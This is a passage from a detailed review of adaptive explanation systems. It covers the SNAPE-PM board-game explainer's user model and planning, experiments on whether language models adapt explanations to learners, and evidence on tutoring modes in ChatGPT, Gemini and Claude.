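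The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the program assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to low, medium and high expertise. From one step to the next, the level stays the same with probability 0.8. Otherwise, low and high change to medium, and medium changes to low or high with equal probability. The user then clicks the happy smiley.

| Expertise | Before | After possible change | Chance of positive feedback | Product | New estimate |
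|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.176 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.168 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 0.4, so the program divides each by 0.4 to get probabilities that add up to 1. If low counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, the average estimate has risen from 0.50 to 0.64.

If the user had done nothing, the chances in the fourth column would have been 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the average would have fallen to 0.41. SNAPE-PM draws a conclusion from silence, which Moore and Paris refused to do without further research. The formula for expertise treats silence the same as an unhappy smiley, since neither is positive feedback. Other parts of the model can count silence as a good sign. For example, the program treats a user who seems cooperative as likely to have mentioned a problem.

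### Ways of saying the same thing

SNAPE-PM can provide a new fact, deepen one that the user hasn't yet understood, or answer a question. For each of these actions it has several *moves*, which are different ways of presenting the same information.

It has two moves for a new fact. It can state plainly that your opponent picks your next piece, or it can contrast this with chess, where you choose for yourself. The program predicts the level of understanding that each move will produce, where E is the user's average expertise and c is the fact's complexity:

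plain statement = ½ × (1 + 0.5 × E / c)

comparison = ½ × (1 + E² / c)

The two moves tie when E is 0.5, which is where the user in the invented example started. For a fact of complexity 1, the comparison leads 0.70 to 0.66 after the happy smiley, but without feedback the plain statement would have led 0.60 to 0.58. A single click can therefore determine whether the next fact comes with a reference to chess.

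There are four moves for deepening a fact. They differ in how much background they need and in how likely they are to get through to the user, which depends on estimated attentiveness, A:

| | Gets through with probability (1 + A) / 2 | Gets through with probability A |
|---|---|---|
| Suits beginners | Say it again in other words | Give an example |
| Suits experienced players | Add a further detail | Compare with another game |

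With an attentiveness of 0.6, the moves on the left succeed 80% of the time and those on the right 60%. According to the journal version, the difficulty ratings reflect how often each move fails in conversations between people.

Under these rules, the two moves in each row produce the same gain in understanding if they succeed, and the one on the left is always at least as likely to succeed. SNAPE-PM's formulas therefore never favor an example over a rewording. PEA, by contrast, gave examples when its definition had failed. An example may well fail more often in general and still be the best choice for someone who has just failed to understand a statement, but SNAPE-PM's formulas don't account for this.

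The program also adjusts how much it says at once. It calculates the user's capacity as 5 × (1 − cognitive load), so a load of 0.6 gives a capacity of 2. It can then present two connected facts of complexity 1, or a single fact of complexity 2.

### Looking ahead

SNAPE-PM chooses an action and a move using a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. The process consists of possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state.

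A state in SNAPE-PM includes the number of facts in the block, how many of them the user has understood, any open question, the facts under discussion and how well the user understands each, and the four features of the user. If a move succeeds, the dialogue reaches the intended new state. Otherwise, it stays in the current state.

The rewards are never above zero, so it is easier to think of them as costs:

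- Providing a new fact costs 1 minus the average level of understanding of its preconditions.
- Deepening a fact costs 1, plus the number of links between it and the last fact mentioned.
- Answering an open question costs nothing.
- An action that makes no sense at that point, such as answering a question nobody asked, carries a large penalty.

The step with the lowest cost doesn't always belong to the plan with the lowest total cost. Suppose the user has clicked the unhappy smiley and the level of understanding for the last fact has dropped to 0.3. Two new facts have that fact as their only precondition. Providing them immediately would cost 0.7 each, and returning to the earlier fact from one link away would cost 2, for a total of 3.4. Rewording the earlier fact immediately would cost 1, which is more than providing either new fact. But if that raised its level to 0.8, the two new facts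 would cost only 0.2 each, for a total of 1.4.

SNAPE-PM finds such plans by *Monte Carlo tree search*. It simulates many possible sequences of moves, adds up the rewards for each, and more often tries the beginnings that have done well so far. It searches only the current block and considers only moves that make sense at that point, so that it can respond in time for a conversation. It keeps the best two results, or the best three in the journal version. If they involve the same kind of action and neighbouring facts, it combines them in one message.

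In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities stay the same, but here they depend on estimates that change after every message. If attentiveness falls from 0.6 to 0.2, for example, the chance that a rewording gets through falls from 80% to 60%, while the chance that an example gets through falls from 60% to 20%. A plan based on the old figures may no longer work well, so the program builds a new decision process after each update and searches again. This is why Robrecht and colleagues call the process non-stationary. Like EDGE, the program has an outline in advance and works out the details as it goes, but unlike EDGE, it compares whole sequences of steps before it takes the first one.

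### Five simulated listeners

Robrecht and colleagues first tested SNAPE-PM on five simulated listeners, with 140 sessions for each. They named all five after characters from *Harry Potter*. Four of them produced feedback at random with fixed probabilities:

| Listener | No reaction | Smiley | Typed message | Share of reactions that were positive | Average estimated expertise | Average number of steps |
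|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 0.79 | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 30% | 10% | 80% | 0.61 | 173 |
| Harry | 40% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.47 | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0.47 | 482 |

With Hermione and Ron, the program mostly gave new facts, while with Harry and Neville it spent more of its time deepening old ones. It added details for Hermione more often than it reworded, and did the reverse for Harry. When a fact was new, all four got more comparisons than plain statements, and the margin grew with expertise. The preference for comparisons is slightly surprising for Harry and Neville, whose average expertise was just below the point where the formulas switch to plain statements, though their estimates varied a lot within each session.

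The fifth listener, Luna, changed every 30 steps. She could be attentive or inattentive, and quick or slow to understand. Her estimated expertise dropped rapidly when she went from quick to slow while attentive. It rose only very slowly when she went from slow to quick while inattentive, because she reacted to just 30% of the messages and so gave the program little evidence. It rose fast again once she started paying attention.

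The program can thus follow a change in behaviour, but in Luna's case it may have attributed the change to the wrong cause. The journal version defines expertise as constant during the explanation, and only knowledge of the game is supposed to grow. If a player gets tired and stops clicking, the program's estimate of their expertise will fall, even though they have not lost any experience with board games.

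A more serious limitation is that the simulated listeners didn't learn. Neville would reject 70% of the explanations he reacted to, whether he got a rewording, an example or a comparison with chess. The simulation shows that the program responds to feedback by changing its behaviour, but it can't show that the changes help anyone.

Real people are also much quieter. In an earlier study, users typed something in at most about 10% of turns, a level that only Ron matches. In small studies of people explaining things to each other, the figure ranged up to 60%.

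### Tests with people

Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing (2024), in *Changes in Partner Models*, found first evidence that human explainers revise their picture of the listener during an explanation in response to what the listener says. They have since studied this kind of adaptation experimentally in *Cognitive and Interactive Adaptivity to the Explainee in an Explanatory Dialogue* (2026). But these revisions may not improve the explanations, so the benefit needs a separate test.

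In *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations*, Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp (2023) compared three versions of the earlier SNAPE: one that adapted throughout the dialogue, one that adapted in a fixed way, and one that didn't adapt. Both adaptive versions improved general understanding of the game, but only the one that adapted throughout significantly improved deep understanding. Mindlin and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that interactive explanations can take longer and leave users less satisfied.

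In a preregistered study for the journal version, 199 people learned Quarto online from one of three programs. The baseline program stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. The second updated only its estimates of which facts the user had understood and kept the four features at preset values. The third was the full SNAPE-PM. Afterwards, everyone answered 32 questions about the rules and what to do in particular game situations.

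The group with the full program understood the game significantly better than the baseline group, on both the general and deep measures. A rough calculation from the test statistics suggests that a random member of the full group would outscore a random member of the baseline group about 63% of the time. That is close to the 65% for Mindlin and colleagues' clicking group, which received answers that weren't adapted to its members.

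The second group came in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that estimating the four features makes explanations more effective and efficient than adapting to knowledge alone, since that would require the full program to outperform the second one. The full program was also not noticeably quicker, averaging 146 turns compared with 147. It combined several facts in one message slightly more often, in 6.5% of turns compared with 5.7%.

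The evaluation even seems to favour the full program slightly, because the second program used a preset user expertise of 0.75. By the formulas above, the second program would rank comparisons above plain statements for everyone, including people who had hardly ever played a board game. A preset value that suited the average participant would have been fairer.

As in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, people didn't notice that they had learned more. The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought they had understood. Compared with the baseline group, users of the adaptive programs felt more in control but rated the explanation as less consistent. The full program also scored slightly lower than the baseline for relevance and structure.

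### Better choices or more time?

The baseline explanation took 80 turns, and both adaptive programs spent nearly twice as long teaching the same game. They repeated and elaborated on facts that the baseline stated only once. A fixed program that said everything twice might have produced some of the same improvement, but the study did not test one.

Two experiments with a robot that talks about paintings give some idea of what happens when adaptation doesn't come with extra time. In the first, reported in *Modelling Adaptive Presentations in Human-Robot Interaction using Behaviour Trees* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2019), the robot restarted its sentence if the listener looked away and explained a line further if the listener seemed not to understand. A hidden person judged most of the listener's reactions. Each participant heard one adaptive and one fixed presentation, about different paintings,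 each lasting at most five minutes. Participants found the adaptive robot more engaging, but remembered no more from its presentation than from the fixed one.

Mindlin and colleagues cite this research to support their statement that adaptive explanations do not consistently work better than fixed ones. It is weak evidence for a general claim in either direction, because only 27 people's answers counted in the memory test, and some of them remembered almost everything from both presentations while others remembered almost nothing.

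In *Do You Follow?* (2023), Axelsson and Skantze tested a robot that judged listeners' reactions by itself, from head movements and speech. Like SNAPE-PM, it used a knowledge graph to record what the listener had understood. After negative feedback, it spoke more slowly and said less at a time. In the test, 43 people each heard an adaptive and a non-adaptive presentation, both limited to four minutes. With the adaptive robot, they did better on general questions, such as the name of the painter, but worse on questions about details. Axelsson and Skantze suggest that the adaptive robot repeated basic information more often, or packed too many facts into one sentence when the presentation was going well.

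In these experiments, adaptive explainers clearly improved understanding when they also had more time, but showed no gain or a mixed result when they didn't. This pattern may be a coincidence, because the four experiments used different subjects and different ways of adapting. Still, a large part of explaining well is spending more time where it is needed, and an adaptive program can at least save that time with users who don't need it. To find out whether an adaptive program chooses well, researchers would have to compare it with a fixed explanation of the same length.

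Adapting also has drawbacks for some users. In the 2023 robot experiment, 60% of participants preferred the adaptive robot, but 37% preferred the fixed one. Several said the adaptive robot stressed them, and one said its questions about whether he understood made him forget what it had just told him.

### What the program can get wrong

Building the knowledge graph takes a lot of work, because someone has to enter every fact about Quarto along with its complexity, its preconditions and any examples. To make comparisons, the program also needs graphs of other games, such as chess and noughts and crosses. Robrecht and colleagues point out that only the graph is specific to the game, so the rest of the program could teach another subject. But that subject's facts would have to break down as neatly as the rules of a board game.

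The user's feedback is much coarser than the calculations based on it. A smiley doesn't show which part of a message caused trouble or what the trouble was. PEA could at least use its record of the terms it had assumed the user knew to guess what a "Huh?" was about. A happy smiley can also be misleading, because a user who wrongly thinks players choose their own pieces may be content with an explanation of strategy and click on the smile. SNAPE-PM will then raise both the level of understanding and the estimate of expertise, and move on to something harder. It can't check by asking a question, as EDGE did, because its decision process doesn't yet include comprehension questions.

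Nodding and smiling may not reliably show that someone is responding to what they have heard. In the 2023 robot experiment, people knew that the fixed robot would ignore their reactions, but they gave it as much positive and negative feedback as they gave the adaptive one.

Other signals are ambiguous. A person who types slowly and deletes a lot may be struggling with the game or trying to phrase a question politely. An expert who sees no need to click on anything looks like a beginner. PEA could also misjudge users, but they could object to a text they found unclear. Users of SNAPE-PM can't directly correct its estimate of them. If someone types that they often play board games, the estimate of expertise doesn't change, although Robrecht and colleagues agree that it should.

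The program's reasoning can also lead to behaviour that confuses the user. The journal version describes cases where SNAPE-PM interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first, because the user hadn't yet grasped the preconditions for the answer. That order may have been sensible, but SNAPE-PM didn't tell the user that the answer was coming, as a human tutor usually would. The developers plan to have it explain such decisions, and TRR 318's *Project A01*, the research project behind the program, is now studying when explainers should talk openly about how the explanation is going.

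A language model would not need a hand-built graph and could understand a remark about board games without special rules. The Bielefeld group has not yet compared SNAPE-PM with a language model. But Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* that language models had only a limited ability to monitor what people understood and adjust their explanations to it.

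## A test of whether language models adapt to the person they explain to

Fichtel and colleagues ran an experiment in which 277 people each chatted with a language model about one subject. For about half of them, the model had instructions to check what they understood and adjust its explanations accordingly. These participants noticed that the model was more attentive, but they scored no better than the others on a test afterwards.

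### Building an explanation together

The instructions were meant to produce *co-construction*, an idea that Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues set out in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021). In co-construction, the explainer and the explainee build the explanation together and work out what needs explaining as they go. Suppose an algorithm advises a job seeker to get an unusual combination of further qualifications. The job seeker may want reasons, so they can challenge the advice, or help following it. They may not know which until the conversation is under way, and what they learn about the suggested profession may raise new questions.

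This goes further than fitting an explanation to a user's role, personality or expertise in advance. Rohlfing and colleagues describe the process with three things that can all change during the conversation, written here in simplified notation:

- C(t) is what the explainee understands at time t.
- M(t) is the explainer's estimate of C(t), based on the signals the explainee gives.
- G(t) is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand.

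Monitoring updates M, and scaffolding is anything the explainer does to close the gap between M and G. SNAPE-PM has an explicit M, but its G is a fixed set of facts about Quarto, whereas in co-construction G can change too.

The explainer never sees C directly, so if M is too optimistic, the explainer may stop while the explainee is still confused.

Rohlfing and colleagues offered a framework for research but left open which signals an explainer should use and how it should respond to them. They cited an experiment in which pairs of people who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, but noted that such findings still had to be tested for explanations. Language models made this easier to try because they need no hand-built knowledge graph.

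### Two prompts and three topics

Fichtel and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They did not train it further and changed only its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before the conversation. In the plain prompt, they told the model to act as an explainer in a chat. In the longer prompt, called the adaptive prompt here, they also told it to monitor and scaffold, for example by asking questions to find gaps in the user's knowledge and adjusting the complexity of its explanations to the user's answers.

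Each participant learned about Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle, so the model was explaining a subject rather than a prediction. Participants could chat for up to 15 minutes and got a £1.50 bonus if they seemed engaged and motivated to learn. Ordinary users get no bonus, so they may well be less active.

In a pilot study, the researchers told 28 people they would be talking to a chatbot. One put up with long answers instead of asking for shorter ones. Another blamed themselves for not knowing the topic afterwards and didn't consider that the chatbot might have explained it badly. This fits Gilbert's suggestion that people don't ask computers for better explanations because they don't expect to get them. In the main study, the researchers didn't tell participants who or what they were talking to.

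After the chat, participants judged 14 statements about their topic as correct or incorrect, which tested their objective comprehension. One statement was that a complete sleep cycle lasts about 60 minutes. Five multiple-choice questions then tested what the researchers call *enabledness*, the ability to apply what one has learned. One question was which stages of sleep suffer most if someone sleeps only five hours a night. Participants also rated how co-constructive their dialogue partner had been, for example whether it had responded when they signalled that they didn't understand.

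### More questions, similar scores

The adaptive prompt led the model to test people's prior knowledge more often and ask more questions. Participants in turn volunteered more information and were more likely to explain something themselves.

| Average per participant | Plain prompt | Adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat (minutes:seconds) | 12:26 | 13:25 |
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
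| Sentences per reply from the model | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Rating for co-construction (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding before the chat (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated understanding after the chat (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant, but those in the two test scores are not. Participants in this study noticed a better dialogue but did not understand more, whereas in most of the experiments that compared dialogue with static explanations, people who understood more did not notice that they did.

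A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for the difference in comprehension and 5 for the difference in enabledness. The adaptive prompt therefore probably did not raise average comprehension by much, but it could have raised enabledness by up to 8 points.

The similar scores don't show that the model explained badly. Nobody took the tests before the chat, so we don't know how much either group learned, and no group read a fixed text for comparison. Random guessing would score 50% on the comprehension statements, so 75% leaves room for improvement. With the adaptive prompt, replies had about a third fewer sentences, though the sentences were slightly longer. Even with the extra messages, people in that group read roughly a fifth less text and did as well on the tests.

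The replies were still long for a conversation. Twelve sentences of nearly 18 words each come to more than 200 words, whereas EDGE paused after a sentence or two. Replies this long give the explainee few chances to show where they got lost.

### What the model did when people got lost

To see whether the model simplified its explanations when it needed to, Fichtel and colleagues looked for places where a participant signalled non-understanding, and compared the model's explanations before and after. They measured the difficulty of the text with the Gunning fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

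fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 15 words per sentence and 10% long words scores 0.4 × 25 = 10.

The study's preprint reports that the index fell by an average of 15.0% for sleep and 13.8% for black holes, but rose by 37.8% for Quarto. A 37.8% rise would take the example text from 10 to 13.8, or from school level to university level. The researchers conclude that the model adjusted its explanations inconsistently.

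The evidence for this is thin. Only 14 dialogues with the adaptive prompt contained a marked signal of non-understanding, and judging from the reported averages, just two of these were about Quarto. A program also labelled the messages, and it scored 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect, in tests of how well it identified the type of explanatory move. It may therefore have missed many confused participants or marked some who weren't confused.

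A change in the fog index is also a poor measure of whether an explanation has improved. To help someone who doesn't understand how to win at Quarto, the model might describe a row of pieces running diagonally across the board. "Diagonally" counts as a long word, so a helpful example could make the text score as harder to read. The model could also repeat a failed explanation in shorter sentences and appear to have adapted. Fichtel and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying the language is only one way to scaffold. A better test would check whether the model tried another explanation strategy, as PEA did after the second "Huh?", and whether the participant then understood.

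The transcripts show adaptation and its absence more clearly. The researchers closely read nine dialogues chosen from cases at the extremes, so these examples illustrate what can happen but not how often. One participant told the plain model that they had never heard of black holes, got a long reply, and answered, "Yeah, this is a lot can we take it bit by bit". The model later offered a menu of topics, which was easy to use, but choosing a topic shows little about what a person has understood.

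The adaptive prompt, which required the model to ask questions, could also hinder an explanation. One Quarto player was still trying to understand how one player could force the other into a bad position when the model asked them to think of a move that looked bad but was good strategy. The player needed an answer at that point, and wrote, "I have another question, excuse me". The same approach worked well with another participant. The model asked what happens to stars that come too close to a black hole, and the participant replied in their own words that the black hole's pull would tear them apart. That reply gave the model evidence of what the participant understood.

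### A wider spread of scores

Fichtel and colleagues suspected that some participants benefited in a way the averages did not show. With the adaptive prompt, fewer people got about 10 of the 14 comprehension statements right, and more people scored either higher or lower than that. The researchers take this as a sign that co-construction improves comprehension, but not for everyone.

That interpretation is possible, but the spread hardly changed. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, was 15.6 percentage points with the plain prompt and 16.6 with the adaptive one. Two groups of this size would often differ that much by chance. If the prompt did spread the scores out without raising the average, it must have hurt some people about as much as it helped others.

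To find out what might have helped, the researchers checked which kinds of message went with higher comprehension scores in the adaptive group. Participants who gave more explanations themselves tended to score higher (Kendall's tau = 0.16). Ignoring ties, if you picked two participants at random, the one who had explained more would have the higher score about 58% of the time. The correlation between scores and how often the model gave explanations was similar, at 0.17.

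Earlier research on learning has shown that explaining something to yourself or others can improve understanding, so the participants' explanations may have helped them. But the correlation could also have arisen because people who already knew about black holes found it easier both to explain them and to pass the test. The researchers could not rule this out because nobody took the test beforehand. Motivation could also explain the correlation, and more motivated participants did tend to rate the model as more co-constructive. The researchers also looked at several kinds of message, which makes it more likely that some weak correlations arose by chance.

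To settle the question, an experiment could have the model ask a random half of its users to explain each point back. If those users scored higher than the rest, the request would be the cause.

### Do newer models adapt better?

Llama 3.1 is old by 2026 standards, and its successors may not share its weakness. Tests of newer models suggest the weakness persisted at least into 2025, but most of these tests measure something narrower than Fichtel and colleagues did. They typically use simulated students, or score the model's replies without testing whether anyone learned from them. Most also concern tutoring, where the aim is often to have students find the answer themselves.

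*MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring, found a large gap between diagnosing a student's problem and adapting to the student. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 0.72 for insight into the problem but only 0.30 for adaptivity. Even though GPT-5 was told what tone and level of detail a simulated student needed, it tended to go back to its usual neutral style.

In longer exchanges, GPT-5's diagnoses remained good, but it became worse at limiting how much of the solution it gave away. Its score for this fell from 0.18 on the second turn to 0.09 on the third, and to zero when the student asked for the reasoning behind a step. Giving away too much is a failure in a tutor but may not be in an explainer, because someone who asks "Why?" may need the full reason. Tutoring scores should therefore not be used directly to measure how well a model explains.

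#### Fitting an explanation to a level

Adapting to a level the user has stated should be easier than inferring one from a conversation. To test how well models adapt to a stated level, *EduAdapt* (2025) provides nearly 48,000 questions and answers, each aimed at a particular school grade from 1 to 12. Its introduction cites earlier findings that language models have trouble keeping their vocabulary suitably simple across grades.

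*ELI-Why* (2025) had language models explain things to people with different educational backgrounds, from elementary school to graduate school. The intended readers were all adults, but for those with only elementary schooling, GPT-4 often added details such as "playing in the park" or "other kids". It was adapting to a stereotype of that education level. An adult who left school early may lack theoretical knowledge and still find it insulting to be addressed as a child. By contrast, the stereotypes in PEA and EDGE covered only what a user knew.

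A language model may start at a level that suits the user and then drift from it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies of tutoring with language models, cites work on this by Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan. Tutors instructed to keep to a given level of proficiency drifted away from it over long conversations. A user who asked for simple language at the start may therefore have to ask again.

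#### Estimating what someone knows

The model has to estimate a learner's level when nobody states it. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) used records of students' answers to compare Llama 3 8B, a much smaller relative of Fichtel and colleagues' model, with deep knowledge tracing. This older method trains a neural network to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Llama's estimates of what a student had mastered were unstable and did not reliably rise or fall as the student's answers implied they should, even after the researchers had trained it on such records.

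A small model is a weak test, but the same study cites similar problems in larger ones. Borchers and Shou found that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o did not adapt as well as established tutoring programs. According to Adak and colleagues, these models responded only weakly to information about a student's errors, even when it should have changed their instruction.

Unlike SNAPE-PM, a language model in an ordinary chat does not explicitly record its estimate of the user. If it gives a beginner an explanation that is too hard, it may have misjudged what the beginner knew, or it may have judged correctly but failed to adapt the explanation. Fichtel and colleagues could not tell which had happened with Quarto.

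#### Asking for clarification and trying something else

*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests of models from 2025. It tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as mathematics tutors for a student played by another language model. At each turn, the simulated student did one of nine things, such as demanding the answer or getting distracted. All nine were equally likely, so rare situations came up as often as common ones. A language model then judged whether the tutor had followed whichever of 12 rules applied to the situation.

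The general-purpose models had either a short prompt or a long one that described good tutoring, as in Fichtel and colleagues' experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, both with the long prompt. But that prompt contained the rules the judge applied, so their scores show that they could follow instructions but not that a student would have learned more. All the models had most trouble with clarifying ambiguous messages and with *Socratic questioning* (leading students to an answer through questions). Clarifying matters more here because a confused person can often ask only a vague follow-up question.

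Of the 12 rules, the one on explaining and adapting comes closest to testing whether a tutor changes its approach after a failure. The judge was least accurate on this rule. On conversations with known correct judgements, it was right 72% of the time for this rule, compared with 84.4% overall and 50% for guessing. So there is little good evidence on whether newer models abandon an explanation that has failed. A language model can usually see its earlier explanations in the conversation, but unlike PEA, it has no rule that stops it from using the same strategy again.

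#### From better replies to better learning

Even a reliable judge of replies would not show what people learn from them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models wrote explanations to teach people a learning strategy, and other language models rated them. People who got the highly rated explanations did no better than people who learned on their own. Short explanations by human experts helped learners who started out stronger, though this came from an exploratory analysis of subgroups. The models that rated the explanations had not marked any down for being too complex.

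Few studies estimate a learner's state, adapt to that estimate and measure the result. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 20 explicitly estimated the learner's state, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what to do next. Only nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured an outcome such as learning or success on a task. It is therefore harder to show how much people would gain from language models that adapt well than to show that the models often adapt badly.

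The review does include some encouraging results with real students. In a high school, Chung and colleagues combined a language-model tutor with a separate program that used signals from the students' interactions to choose practice problems of suitable difficulty. After five months, these students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who had received the problems in a fixed order. The program adapted the problems, not the explanations, so the result doesn't contradict Fichtel and colleagues. It does suggest that a language model need not do all the adapting. The model could handle the conversation, as EDGE's dialogue rules did, while another program keeps track of the learner.

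None of these studies repeats Fichtel and colleagues' experiment with a newer model and human participants. The models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Those newer models may adapt better, but higher user ratings alone would not show this, since Llama 3.1 received higher ratings with a longer prompt.

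## Tutoring modes and long conversations in general-purpose assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a widely used general-purpose assistant with a tutoring mode that closely resembles Fichtel and colleagues' adaptive prompt. In this mode, the assistant guides the user through a subject with questions instead of simply answering. People also ask the assistant why it gave certain advice, and that explanation has to be accurate about the assistant's reasons as well as about the world.

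### What the modes are meant to do

OpenAI introduced study mode for ChatGPT in 2025. In *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*, a notice to students at California State University, Northridge, Aguirre writes that study mode asks questions to find out the user's goals and skill level, then explains in short sections that start simple and become more complex. According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it can check understanding by asking open-ended questions, giving feedback on the answers, and quizzing the user one question at a time before explaining what to review.

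Users can also ask study mode to slow down, use simpler words or give an analogy. That gives them more explanation strategies than PEA had, but they have to know which one they need, whereas PEA picked the next strategy itself when the user just typed "Huh?"

If memory is on, ChatGPT may also draw on past chats. This could spare a returning user the opening questions, but a record of what someone has discussed doesn't show what they understood. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026) argue in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* that such memory does not adequately model an audience, partly because it may not separate what users know from what they misunderstand. PEA had a similar flaw, since it treated programmers as if they understood every function in their code.

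At launch, OpenAI ran study mode on custom system instructions, the same technique Fichtel and colleagues used. It chose this approach so that it could change the mode quickly in response to feedback, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently between conversations. It planned to train the mode's behaviour into its models later, and was exploring ways to track a student's progress across conversations.

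Google's version, Guided Learning, asks students step-by-step questions instead of giving them final answers. On November 3, Google announced that it was adding the mode to Google Classroom worldwide and piloting it in Google Search for some American schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Anthropic launched its learning mode in April 2025, at first for universities. It asks students, for example, how they would approach a problem and what evidence supports their conclusion.

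ChatGPT also adapts to users who have not chosen a mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for people aged 13 to 17. The company applies it automatically when its system estimates that someone is under 18. OpenAI added flashcards and quizzes in October, according to *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Age is a reasonable basis for safety rules, but it is a poor guide to how much someone knows about a subject such as electrical circuits.

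### What the companies' behaviour documents ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave in general. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) gives the example of a tutoring service that tells the model to offer ninth-grade students hints instead of full answers. If a student tells the model to ignore this and solve the problem, the model should keep working through the problem with the student.

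In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider the goals behind a request and the user's unstated standards. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can just supply it. If the person has said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account.

Both examples are about whether to help people do something or do it for them. That choice is an important part of fitting an answer to the user, but the examples don't cover what the model should do when a student has read an explanation twice and still doesn't follow it.

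### What students learn

The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review published in November, covers studies that could show whether AI had caused people to learn more or less. Of the 1,686 papers the hub had collected, 52 met that standard. Most of the research on students took place in universities, and none of it established that gains last long.

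Students did better when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it. Those who used AI knew more than the others, both immediately and a week later. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week summary of the review, that some uses looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

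The review includes one trial of Guided Learning and one of study mode. Google and its partner Fab AI ran the first in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some classes used Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the others had their usual teaching. Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already stronger in mathematics gained more.

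The dialogue can't be credited with the whole gain, because students also worked in pairs, followed objectives set by their teachers, used prepared prompts and took part in class discussions. An ordinary chatbot or a good worksheet might have produced some of the same gain in lessons organised that way. The analysis also covered only 1,423 of the 1,763 students who enrolled.

The study mode trial involved 90 tenth graders in Taiwan. Students who did inquiry activities with study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates and those who did no activities. The result shows that the mode can be useful, but not that its questions work better than a plain explanation from the same model.

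The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes a trial planned for 2027 that should provide that comparison. Year 10 pupils in up to 63 English schools will revise science with an assistant in guided mode, with the same kind of assistant in standard mode, or without AI. They will take an unaided test one to two weeks later.

Two smaller experiments, both of which appear in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, have already compared guided with unguided use, although the researchers guided the students rather than the model. Gan and colleagues had 95 undergraduates review material on construction engineering. Those who used an assistant with a structured framework for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while unguided use made almost no difference. But when Franco and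 colleagues had 572 students learn some Esperanto, brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn produced no benefit, and students with access to ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions.

#### Hints or answers

All three companies built their modes around asking questions before giving answers. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye in which those who had practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17% worse on an exam than those who'd had no AI. A version that gave hints, using guidance from teachers, largely avoided this harm.

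An experiment with 199 American college students found the opposite. They worked on tasks about designing multimedia lessons and received feedback from GPT-5. One group got the right answer with an explanation immediately, while the other first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The second group felt more encouraged and more independent and put in more effort, but scored lower on the test.

Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may explain the difference, since teachers supplied it in Türkiye and GPT-5 wrote it in the American study. The task probably matters too. A student who is given the answer to a homework exercise can lose the benefit of doing it, but someone who asks why a diaphragm makes a current vary isn't doing an exercise. That person may find a question in return just another obstacle, as Fichtel and colleagues' Quarto player did.

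#### Enjoying the conversation

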